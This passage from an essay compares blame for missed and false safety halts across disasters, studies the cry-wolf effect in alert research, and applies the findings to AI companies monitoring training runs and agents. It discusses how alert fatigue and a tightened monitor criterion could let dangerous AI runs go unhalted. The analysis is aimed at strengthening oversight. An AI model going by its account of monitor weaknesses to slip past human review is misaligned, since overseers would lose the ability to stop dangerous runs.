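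Stopping would have caused little disruption that day. Earlier in the evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. But Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, saw that a minimum temperature of 53°F would amount to a new rule, and said that NASA might be unable to launch until April. The consequences of a halt can include all the later halts that the same reasoning would require.

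Lund testified that contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove it was unsafe. In effect, a halt now required near certainty of danger, when a modest doubt had previously been enough. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved it, since five of the seals held even on the day of the accident.

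Before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, did consider the blame that could follow a missed halt. He told NASA managers that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry, but they launched anyway.

The commission blamed both a flawed decision-making system and two groups of managers. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had decided not to take the matter higher. Four higher-ranking officials, including the launch director, said they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. The people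 with the most power to stop it therefore received less of the blame because nobody had told them about the danger, which could teach managers that it is safer not to ask.

The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported a month after the Challenger accident that the commission's chairman had called NASA's process "clearly flawed". The Christian Science Monitor's *Highlights of the Rogers Commission report* covered the final report, which President Reagan received in June. Nobody was prosecuted, but Mulloy and the director of Marshall retired that year, and Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified, then restored him when members of Congress protested.

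NASA had also called off a launch attempt the day before the accident because of crosswinds. That evening the CBS newsreader Dan Rather mocked the delay as costly and embarrassing, but he directed his mockery at NASA as a whole, and no one lost a job over it.

### Twenty minutes on the neighbouring platforms

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by Occidental, exploded at about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988. The disaster killed 167 people. A pipeline that Piper Alpha shared with two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, was leaking oil into the fire, but both platforms kept sending oil through the pipeline.

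At about 10.20, the heat burst the gas pipe from Tartan. The pipe released about three tonnes of gas per second at first, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the pipe would probably have lasted longer if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before it burst. According to SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the causes of accidents, he was less sure that stopping later would have helped. The managers on Claymore and Tartan therefore had about 20 minutes in which a halt would probably have given the men on Piper Alpha some more time.

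The explosion had cut their communications with Piper Alpha. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that the crews didn't feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore. If so, the delay is weak evidence that they feared blame, because someone who believes a decision belongs to head office may wait even if nobody would punish her for acting.

It is also unclear how much a halt would have achieved. The engineering blog moonmetrix argues that a faster shutdown almost certainly wouldn't have averted the disaster, because nobody could have emptied the gas pipes quickly enough.

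Cullen's report appeared in November 1990, 28 months after the fire. He found that Occidental's senior managers were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe and that workers were poorly prepared for a major emergency. He also criticised the government's inspections as superficial. The opposition spokesman Frank Dobson claimed in the British Parliament that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations (Hansard, 1990).

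The energy secretary sent the report to Scotland's chief prosecutor, but Occidental never faced criminal charges over the fire, as Book My Course's *Piper Alpha oil installation fire and explosion* notes. The company sued 26 contractors to recover the compensation it had paid. But a court had fined Occidental over a 1987 accident that killed one man and involved failures in the same work-permit system. A prosecutor may find it easier to prove who caused one death in an ordinary accident than who caused 167 in a disaster that destroyed most of the evidence.

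Dobson asked whether Scotland would join England as a country where a "truthful, conscience-stricken, engine driver" went to jail while powerful corporations went free. He was probably thinking of Robert Morgan, who drove a train past a red signal at Purley, near London, in 1989 and hit another train. Five people died, and Morgan went to prison for manslaughter. In 2007 the Court of Appeal heard that other drivers had passed the same signal at red and quashed his conviction, shifting the blame from him to the railway 18 years after the crash.

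### One evacuation too many and one too few

In August 1976, the French authorities in Guadeloupe ordered about 72,000 people to leave the area around the La Soufrière volcano, which had begun to emit steam and ash. Volcanologists quarrelled in public about the danger. Claude Allègre, who ran the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, believed a deadly eruption was possible, while his colleague Haroun Tazieff thought the risk was slight. No magma reached the surface, nobody died in an eruption, and the evacuees spent months away from their homes and farms.

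Critics blamed Allègre and the officials for a false halt, but Tazieff, who had opposed the evacuation, was the one who lost his post at the institute. Allègre and Tazieff both later served in the French government. Some later studies suggest that magma had risen and stalled underground, so the danger may have been real.

Nine years later, Colombia faced a similar choice at Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano. The government was unwilling to pay for an early evacuation or risk the political damage of a needless one. Geologists finished a preliminary hazard map only on 7 October 1985 and a revised one on 12 November. The volcano erupted the next day and melted part of the ice, which sent mudflows down the valleys. The mud took more than two hours to reach the town of Armero, but most residents were still there. About 23,000 people died in the disaster.

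Several people could have ordered an evacuation, including national ministers, the regional governor and local mayors, but they did not all know the same things. PreventionWeb's *Colombia* records that geologists and other experts had warned the authorities weeks and days beforehand. But according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), Armero's own officials never recognised how much danger the town was in.

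This is the best evidence among these disasters that fear of a false alarm delayed a halt. That fear was only one cause, since the scientific forecasts were also imprecise and the local authorities had little preparation. It is also unclear whether the government feared personal blame more than the expense. Scientific American's *November 13, 1985* recounts an intense argument about responsibility afterward, but the argument covered so many officials and agencies that no one person came to symbolize the failure.

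The Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* did name the official who gave the false alarm that followed. Noemí Sanín, Colombia's communications minister, announced on national radio and television on the Saturday after the eruption that the volcano had erupted again. The mistake didn't end her career, and she later became foreign minister, though a false alarm a few days after thousands of deaths is easier to forgive than one that comes before any disaster.

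### The scientists of L'Aquila

The clearest example of personal blame for a miss comes from Italy. By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the city of L'Aquila for months. A technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict a large one by measuring radon gas. In late March, officials reported him to the police for spreading alarm after people in Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres away, expected an earthquake that didn't come.

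On 31 March, government advisers met in L'Aquila to discuss the tremors. Around the time of the meeting, a senior civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the small shocks were releasing energy and that there was no danger. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April, a large earthquake killed 309 people. Some victims' relatives said their families would normally have spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but stayed inside because the experts had reassured them.

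In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given the public false comfort, not that they should have predicted the earthquake. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the appeal court's decision in November 2015, more than six and a half years after the earthquake.

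The two errors drew very different punishments. Giuliani was in trouble with the police within days. The experts waited years for a verdict, but they faced prison. Giuliani's method also had little scientific support, so officials had reason to object to his warnings even before one failed.

Leaving people in their homes may have been the right decision. In 2010 the seismologist Thomas van Stiphout and two colleagues compared the cost of evacuating L'Aquila with the number of lives it could have been expected to save, and found that the tremors had not raised the probability of a large earthquake enough to justify an evacuation. That doesn't excuse telling people there was no danger. The experts could have described the risk honestly and let residents decide, which would have taken almost no effort.

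### A utility blamed for a fire and for power cuts

The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was blamed for both missed and false-alarm halts within a year. On 8 November 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower that was about a century old. The live line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

PG&E had warned customers that it might shut off power because of dry winds, but decided the conditions were not bad enough. Its shutoff rules at the time exempted high-voltage lines like the one that failed. The person who decided against a shutoff that morning therefore probably could not have prevented the fire, though better maintenance or a broader shutoff policy might have.

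On 9 October 2019, with strong winds forecast again, PG&E began cutting power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, affecting over two million people. Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the company, its website crashed, and police investigated a report that someone had shot at one of its trucks. Inspectors later found more than 100 places where the wind had damaged equipment. Any of these might have started a fire if the power had been on, so the shutdown was probably correct for some lines and a false halt for many others.

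| | Camp Fire, 2018 | Power cuts, autumn 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims** | 85 dead; thousands of homes lost | Millions without power, often for days; spoiled food, closed businesses and danger to people who used medical equipment |
| **First blame** | Victims sued within a week | Customers and politicians complained at once |
| **Main penalties** | Guilty plea to 84 counts of manslaughter; fine of about $3.5 million; large payments to victims | Penalty of about $106 million, including $86 million already credited to customers |
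| **Time to those penalties** | 19 months to the guilty plea | About two years |
| **People named** | The chief executive left after two months; prosecutors charged no individual | Regulators questioned the new chief executive in public within ten days; he stayed until the following summer |

The fire cost PG&E far more than the criminal fine, which came to about $42,000 for each death in the guilty plea. PG&E had already filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of what it expected to owe for fires. It agreed to pay victims of the Camp Fire and several earlier fires $13.5 billion, partly in shares, as well as paying insurers and local governments. Comparing only the fines would leave out these payments and make the power cuts look like the worse offence.

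The halt threshold gives a rough idea of how these payments affected PG&E's incentives. The insurer Munich Re estimated that the Camp Fire caused $16.5 billion in losses. Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the first large power cut could cost Californians as much as $2.5 billion. If a cut were certain to prevent such a fire, it would be worthwhile for society if the probability of fire was above 2.5/16.5, or about 15%. But PG&E paid only about $0.1 billion in penalties for the cuts. If it had to pay half the losses from a fire, its own threshold would be 0.1/8.25, or about 1%.

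By these figures, the missed halt cost PG&E far more than the false halt, both in total and as a share of the harm, which suggests that PG&E had a financial reason to cut power too readily. The figures leave out the deaths, the electricity PG&E couldn't sell and the damage to its reputation. California's courts can make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns even if it wasn't negligent. But in 2023 the state's supreme court blocked a customer's lawsuit over the power cuts because the suit would have interfered with the regulator's authority.

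Newsom and many other critics also said PG&E needed such enormous power cuts because it had neglected its lines for years. The regulator penalized PG&E for failing to warn tens of thousands of customers, including more than 1,000 with medical needs, not for deciding to turn off the power. Much of the anger about the halt was therefore about PG&E's earlier neglect and its poor handling of the shutoff, rather than excessive caution.

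Two weeks after the first cut, PG&E drew criticism both for shutting off power and for leaving it on. It switched off many local lines in Sonoma County but left a high-voltage line running, and a fault on that line started the Kincade Fire. Some people who had lost their electricity as a precaution then had to flee the fire.

### Organisations, systems and people

| Missed halt | Where most of the blame fell | What happened to individuals | Time taken |
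|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Two organisations and their system for passing on warnings | Early retirements and transfers | One month to the first official criticism; over four months to the final report |
| Piper Alpha | The operator and the government's inspection system | No prosecutions | 28 months to the report |
| Nevado del Ruiz | Many agencies and levels of government | No single person came to stand for the failure | Public argument at once, but no single verdict |
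| L'Aquila | Seven people | Seven convictions, one of which survived appeal | Three and a half years to the convictions; over six and a half to the final ruling |
| Camp Fire | The company | The chief executive left; no prosecutions of individuals | 19 months to the guilty plea |

These cases refute the claim that hardly anyone is blamed for a miss, at least when many people die, but they give some support to the weaker claim that the blame is less personal. L'Aquila was the only case in which a court convicted individuals, and the only conviction that lasted was of the man who had told the public on television not to worry. Morgan, the train driver, had also done something that investigators could trace to a single moment. Prosecutors have a much harder time building a case against someone who merely fails to forward a concern, as Reinartz did before the Challenger launch.

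However, blame for the false halts wasn't very personal either. Newspapers named Sanín, and Allègre's opponents attacked him by name, but nobody went to prison and both had successful careers. PG&E's customers mostly blamed the company. The false halts drew blame sooner, but they also harmed people sooner and more visibly. The difference in the delay before blame is much smaller if it is measured from when the harm became public. Victims of the Camp Fire, for example, sued PG&E within a week.

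### Why investigators look for systems

An investigator can stop at the person who made the last mistake, but if she asks why that person made it, she usually finds somebody else's decision. SINTEF's researchers describe a chain in which choices at one level of an organisation set the conditions under which people at the level below work. The night shift on Piper Alpha didn't know that a safety valve was missing when they started a pump, because the handover was poor and the work permit system was badly run. Managers had not checked that system properly, and the government's understaffed inspectors had missed obvious faults.

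Each step adds people who share the blame. The engineer in the earlier calculation already had little to fear from a missed halt when she shared the blame with four colleagues, and an inquiry like Cullen's may divide the blame among dozens of people and several institutions. This could weaken an individual's reason to halt, even as it exposes faults in the organisation.

The usual defence is that people tell investigators more if they don't expect punishment, and that a careless person's replacement will be in the same position. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on Challenger supports the second point. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, early press coverage led her to expect misconduct, but she concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's rules and gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal. If she is right, dismissing Mulloy before the launch might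 have changed nothing, because his successor would have inherited the same beliefs.

One danger of punishing individuals is that experts who fear prison may refuse to advise or may warn about everything. The day after the L'Aquila convictions, the head of Italy's national commission on major risks and other members resigned in protest, saying that they could not work calmly under such conditions.

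Systemic findings can lead to reform. The British government accepted Cullen's recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the department that also promoted oil production. Operators then had to show a regulator that they had identified the major dangers on each platform and could control them. This put the burden of proof on the operators, just as Lund thought it should have been on those who wanted to launch Challenger.

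But organisations don't always learn from such findings. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and investigators found organisational failures much like those of 1986. Punishment doesn't guarantee improvement either. Occidental had paid its fine for the 1987 accident but, according to Dobson, had not changed the arrangements that contributed to it. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha* quotes Cullen's view that the underlying reasons for major accidents tend to recur. SINTEF's researchers, writing about an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas, argue that learning requires a correct diagnosis and people with the time, knowledge, equipment and authority to work differently.

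An inquiry can blame an organisation's systems and still hold individuals responsible. A company could promise not to punish staff who honestly misjudge an alert, while still dismissing a manager who hid one. The promise would also have to cover halts that turn out to be false alarms, or staff would be safer keeping quiet and letting the AI run.

### The misses nobody investigates

Inquiries follow disasters, so they give a distorted picture of what usually happens after a missed halt. In July 1985, after finding serious damage to a seal, NASA formally restricted further shuttle launches. Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and all six came back safely. The danger was real each time, but no presidential commission examined the waivers until the crew of the next flight died.

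Suppose managers miss 1,000 real dangers and 20 of these misses end in disaster. Inquiries examine all 20 and blame a named manager in five cases. The chance of personal blame for a miss is then 0.5%, but anyone who relied on the inquiries would estimate it at 25%. Managers see many misses pass without consequences, so they may judge the risk to their careers more accurately than someone who has read every report.

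The evacuation of Guadeloupe and PG&E's power cuts are well known because they disrupted so many lives. Small false halts seldom become public, so there is no reliable rate of blame for false halts to compare with the 0.5%.

Aviation has a partial remedy in a confidential scheme, run by NASA since 1976, through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes, including harmless ones. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The scheme has revealed many errors that no inquiry would have examined. But reporting is voluntary, so even a very large number of reports can't show what share of all misses comes to anyone's attention.

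## Whether repeated false alarms weaken later ones

A company that forgives every false halt could still be in trouble if its staff stop taking alerts seriously. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf appears.

Repeated false alarms may lead to three changes, which don't always happen together. People may trust a warning less, they may act on it less often or more slowly, and whoever gives the warnings may become reluctant to give another. For example, an engineer might complain that her monitor is useless but still stop every run it flags, while another might say she trusts hers but take an hour to look at an alert.

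### How much distrust is justified

In the hypothetical monitoring case, about 96% of the halts under the best policy are false alarms. But on average each halt wastes about $48 million and prevents about $220 million of harm, so the sceptic would be wrong to oppose the policy, even though they are right to doubt any single halt.

A long run of false halts isn't much evidence against the policy either. Even if the monitor works exactly as designed, there is about a 40% chance that 20 halts in a row will all be false.

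Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that 4.4% of halts are correct, as the monitor's designers claim, or that only 0.2% are. Each false halt makes the lower figure slightly more likely. She should ignore the next halt only after 34 false halts in a row, when the probability of danger, calculated by Bayes' rule, first falls below the 1% halt threshold.

People may stop following warnings much sooner than that. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. In one set of 60 nights, a computer aid recommended salting on 42, and on 25 of those it didn't freeze. The advice was still good, because salting was cheap compared with the penalty for an icy road. On average, participants followed it for only three nights. Explaining how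 the aid worked, and that following it would pay in the long run, made no difference.

### Shocks and salted roads

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people in a laboratory with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. According to Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less believable. This finding is evidence about trust, but it doesn't show what people would do if they could protect themselves.

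In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested both with another version of the salting game. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how readily the aid recommended salting and analysed the choices of 354 students. A compliance score of 1 means that students' choices matched the advice no more closely than the choices of students who never saw it would by chance.

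| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salting | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights the aid missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

When the aid gave nine more false alarms than it should have (the first row compared with the second), students trusted and followed it less. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as saying that they knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They called the effect moderate. Some of the students' reduced trust and compliance may have been sensible, because an aid that recommends salting at a 10% chance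 of freezing is giving bad advice.

Reducing false alarms below the 64% that came with good advice didn't make students follow the aid more. In the last row, they followed it least even though they trusted it most, perhaps because it had missed more than half of the freezing nights. A company that asked its engineers only whether they trusted a monitor could therefore misjudge whether they would follow it.

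Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues in which people bought protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed an extreme season bought more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season.

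### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good test outside the laboratory of whether false alarms weaken later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher.

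If this is right, false alarms cause deaths. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms could also be more dangerous in some way they did not measure.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing the response by telephoning 804 households within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asking what people had done. Each additional 10 percentage points in a county's false-alarm rate was associated with about 18% lower odds that a household took some protective action and about 39% lower odds that it took shelter instead of doing nothing.

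People didn't seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the counties had false-alarm rates above 50%. People might have become less responsive without noticing why. However, the households came from only 17 places, so some other difference between those places could have produced the result. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

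A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

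Lim and colleagues also asked people how they react to a false alarm. About 58% said it would make them more likely to listen next time, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. Relief and gratitude rose sharply after a false alarm, while anger stayed the same. These are self-reports, and people who say they will listen next time may not do so. Still, taken together, the tornado studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is much less dependable than the fable implies.

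The people who issue the warnings have changed their behaviour more clearly. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 the share of American tornado warnings that are false has fallen, but so has the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect in advance, which they attribute to a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms. In signal detection theory, this means forecasters seem to have raised their criterion for issuing a warning without getting better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that this trade-off wouldn't save lives overall, because shorter notice would add about as many casualties as fewer false alarms would prevent.

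### Pilots and air traffic controllers

An AI company's engineers are more like trained staff who deal with alerts every day than like householders. Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 of these alerts in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* and found that 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft.

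So controllers could judge the danger themselves and did not have to decide whether to trust the machine. An engineer who can read an agent's actions may be in a similar position. If she sees only a suspicion score, she has to judge it by her experience with earlier scores.

Some false-alarm rates are far higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of the warnings American controllers received about aircraft flying too low between airports were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months to be false. The two real alerts were too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond to them.

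In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found a cry-wolf effect among student pilots in a simulated cockpit. While busy with another task, the pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it gave more false warnings. The researchers still thought a fairly high rate of false alarms was justified, because missed conflicts were harmful too.

Laboratory studies that LeClerc and Lim and colleagues review also found that some people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. If it is right 70% of the time, they respond about 70% of the time. Engineers who did this with the monitor in the invented case would act on only 4% of its alerts and let almost every dangerous run continue.

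### The sirens at Carnation

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies downstream of a dam owned by the City of Seattle. On 28 July 2020, sirens there falsely announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to leave. Residents jammed the roads. The sirens kept going for 38 minutes because operators couldn't turn them off. There were seven more false alarms by March 2024.

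Mayor Jim Ribail told the Valley Record that he went to the town's evacuation hill during three of the false alarms "and no one showed up" (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025). One resident, Collienne Becker, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She had fled by car in 2020, fearing for her life, and still left town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly siren test.

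The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) confirmed that some residents, officials and Seattle staff had lost confidence in the sirens. But nobody counted how many people left town during each alarm. If the hill was empty, residents may have ignored the siren, driven somewhere else or quickly learned that the alarm was false.

They had good reason to distrust the sirens. A safety assessment put the chance of the dam failing at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the sirens had been giving about two false alarms a year. At that rate, assuming the sirens were certain to sound in a real failure, only about one alarm in 20,000 would have been real.

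Leaving could still make sense. If staying through a real failure meant certain death, each evacuation would spare a resident a 1 in 20,000 risk of dying, roughly the risk of being killed on a 4,000-mile drive in the United States. Most people would walk up a hill to avoid that risk, though they might not join a traffic jam of panicked drivers. A flood would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town, so it's also reasonable to spend ten minutes checking first, if somebody can say whether the dam is failing. In 2020 even the town's officials couldn't find out while the sirens were sounding.

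In March 2024, the federal regulator told Seattle that the frequent tests and false alarms had "clearly become detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety", so Seattle turned the sirens off and relied on phone alerts, radio and television to warn people. The city switched them back on in November 2025 and now tests them once a year. It also agreed to pay Carnation $500,000 in damages.

Not everyone became complacent. The director of a centre for older people in Carnation told Nautilus that the alarms had left it better prepared to evacuate. After a state agency in Hawaii mistakenly warned of an incoming missile in 2018, some residents said they would take more precautions next time, but at least one said he would never trust the agency again.

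### What keeps people responding

Telling people the probability of danger seems to help. In the salting game, students who saw the chance of freezing along with the aid's recommendation made decisions that were about $50 a night better on average than those of students who saw only the recommendation. They also trusted and followed the aid more. By comparison, cutting false alarms from 68% to 64% gained about $37 a night, and cutting them further to 60% gained only about $7.

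A false alarm also damages trust less when the alert includes a probability. An engineer who investigates an alert that reads only "danger" and finds nothing may reasonably conclude that it was mistaken, whereas finding nothing doesn't contradict an alert that gave a 4% chance of danger.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards may also preserve trust, though the evidence is thinner. LeClerc reviews research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, but 35% described a warning given without good reason. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a tornado warning was false or why, so people have to guess which kind they received.

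Washington State's emergency agency mistakenly set off tsunami sirens along the coast. Goldstein-Street reports in *WA Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* that the agency quickly admitted its staff had acted before they fully understood a warning meant for Alaska. Matt Lessnau, a councillor in one of the coastal towns, still feared that residents wouldn't believe the next siren. After an honest explanation, people can trust a warner's motives again and still doubt her competence.

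The effect of false alarms should also depend on how disruptive it is to comply. Sheltering from a tornado may take a few minutes, and a controller can check an alert in seconds. Evacuating a town or halting a training run is far more disruptive, so people have more reason to resent a false alarm and look for an excuse to ignore the next one. The studies above differ in too many other ways to show how much of the effect comes from this disruption. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again, so even a very disruptive false alarm doesn't always make people ignore later ones.

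### Alerts inside an AI company

In the invented case, following the best policy costs society about $30 million per flagged run. If engineers came to ignore half of the alerts at random, the cost would rise to about $65 million.

Suppose the company responds by raising the monitor's criterion until the monitor produces half as many false halts. It then catches 74% of dangerous runs instead of 89%. If engineers act on every remaining alert, the cost is about $36 million, much less than if they ignored half the alerts. But if they were already ignoring fewer than about 8% of alerts, the stricter monitor would make things worse. The company needs to know how its staff respond to alerts before it accepts a lower detection rate to regain their trust.

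It could find out by slipping recordings of real incidents in among the alerts and timing the response. This would avoid the problem with the West African records, in which real alerts were too rare to draw conclusions from. The drills would have to be infrequent enough that staff didn't start assuming every alert was a drill.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule offers some protection against the cry-wolf effect, because a run is supposed to pause if the engineer ignores an alert. But after clearing 50 harmless flags, an engineer might need less evidence to declare the next one harmless. A reviewer who looked only at response times would miss this.

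Managers can also make staff reluctant to raise the alarm. If they praise a safety team for reducing its false halts without checking how many dangers it missed, they may repeat what happened with tornado warnings.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Public warnings about AI models have a much shorter history. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and online impersonations, so it published a much smaller version instead. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

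When OpenAI announced a staged release of GPT-2, many researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and some complained that they couldn't check its claims without the model. The press often reduced the announcement to the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been more tentative, and described the staged release partly as an experiment in how to publish such models responsibly. But it gave no probability of serious misuse, so nobody could say afterwards how wrong it had been.

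The warning about GPT-2 itself looks like a false alarm, because the feared wave of misuse didn't follow the full model's release. The delay also did little harm, since GPT-2 was a research model that nobody yet depended on. The broader worry about machine-written text was better founded, as later, more capable models did make spam and impersonation easier.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before such abilities became widespread. Critics accused the company of hype and of spreading panic, much as others had accused OpenAI in 2019 over its GPT-2 announcement. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had worked on that announcement at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic.

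The similarity doesn't establish that people dismissed Mythos Preview because of GPT-2, since critics had other grounds for suspicion. Anthropic benefits when customers think its models are powerful, and most outsiders couldn't test the model because they didn't have access to it. Showing a cry-wolf effect would require evidence that people who remembered GPT-2 believed Anthropic less because of it. Researchers could test this by reminding a random half of survey respondents about GPT-2 before describing the Mythos Preview release to everyone, then comparing how seriously the two groups took the danger.

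It is easier to say how much the GPT-2 warning should have reduced trust in AI companies. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the companies are honest but cautious, with 4.4% of their warnings proving right, or that they are selling hype, with only 0.2% proving right. A single false alarm should lower her confidence in their honesty from 50% to about 49%. If she had instead expected 50% of warnings to prove right from honest companies and 5% from companies selling hype, the same false alarm should lower it to about 34%. A company that warns about unlikely dangers therefore has good reason to say at the outset how unlikely they are.

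The two warnings also differed in how easily outsiders could check them. The 2019 warning was about a wave of fake news that hadn't happened yet, so nobody could inspect it. A software flaw already exists, and the software's maintainers can confirm it whether or not they trust the company that reported it.

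## Pauses of vaccines and medicines

Records of halts are better in medicine than in most other fields. When a regulator pauses a vaccine, the date is public, health services know roughly how many doses they have given, and doctors keep studying the suspected danger for years. Because a vaccine pause is also a public warning, researchers can study whether a halt reduces trust among millions of people who had no part in the decision.

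### Before approval

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so by default patients go without. Approving a harmful drug is a missed halt, which writers on the FDA usually call a Type I error. Holding back a good drug is a false halt, which they usually call a Type II error.

Critics of the FDA argue that its officials fear missing a bad drug far more than delaying a good one. According to FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), newspapers write about the people a bad drug kills, while those who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". Cato Institute's *FDA's Dr. Nos* points out that drug companies seldom protest about delays because they are reluctant to antagonise the FDA or alarm their investors. If these critics are right, fear of blame makes officials too slow to allow products onto the market.

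Most of the evidence is testimony. The Patriot Post (2018) quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in 1974, as saying he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* gives the rest of his remark, that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his supervisor wouldn't sign the approval because such a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* summarises Miller's general view that mistaken approvals lead to investigations, while mistaken delays go almost unnoticed.

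These sources are not neutral. Schmidt had reason to resent the hearings, and many of those who quote him want a weaker FDA. His remark also predates the AIDS epidemic, when activists protested at the agency's headquarters in 1988 for faster access to new drugs. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* treats AIDS as a rare exception and adds that officials under such pressure could always claim to be just doing their job.

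A regulator can also become famous for a correct halt. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. By then thousands of babies had been born with deformed limbs in countries that had allowed the drug, so people could see what she had prevented.

Caution may also be justified. A contributor to Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA* replies that most candidate drugs don't do what their makers hope, and that many do something dangerous. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so a regulator who rejects many drugs will often be right.

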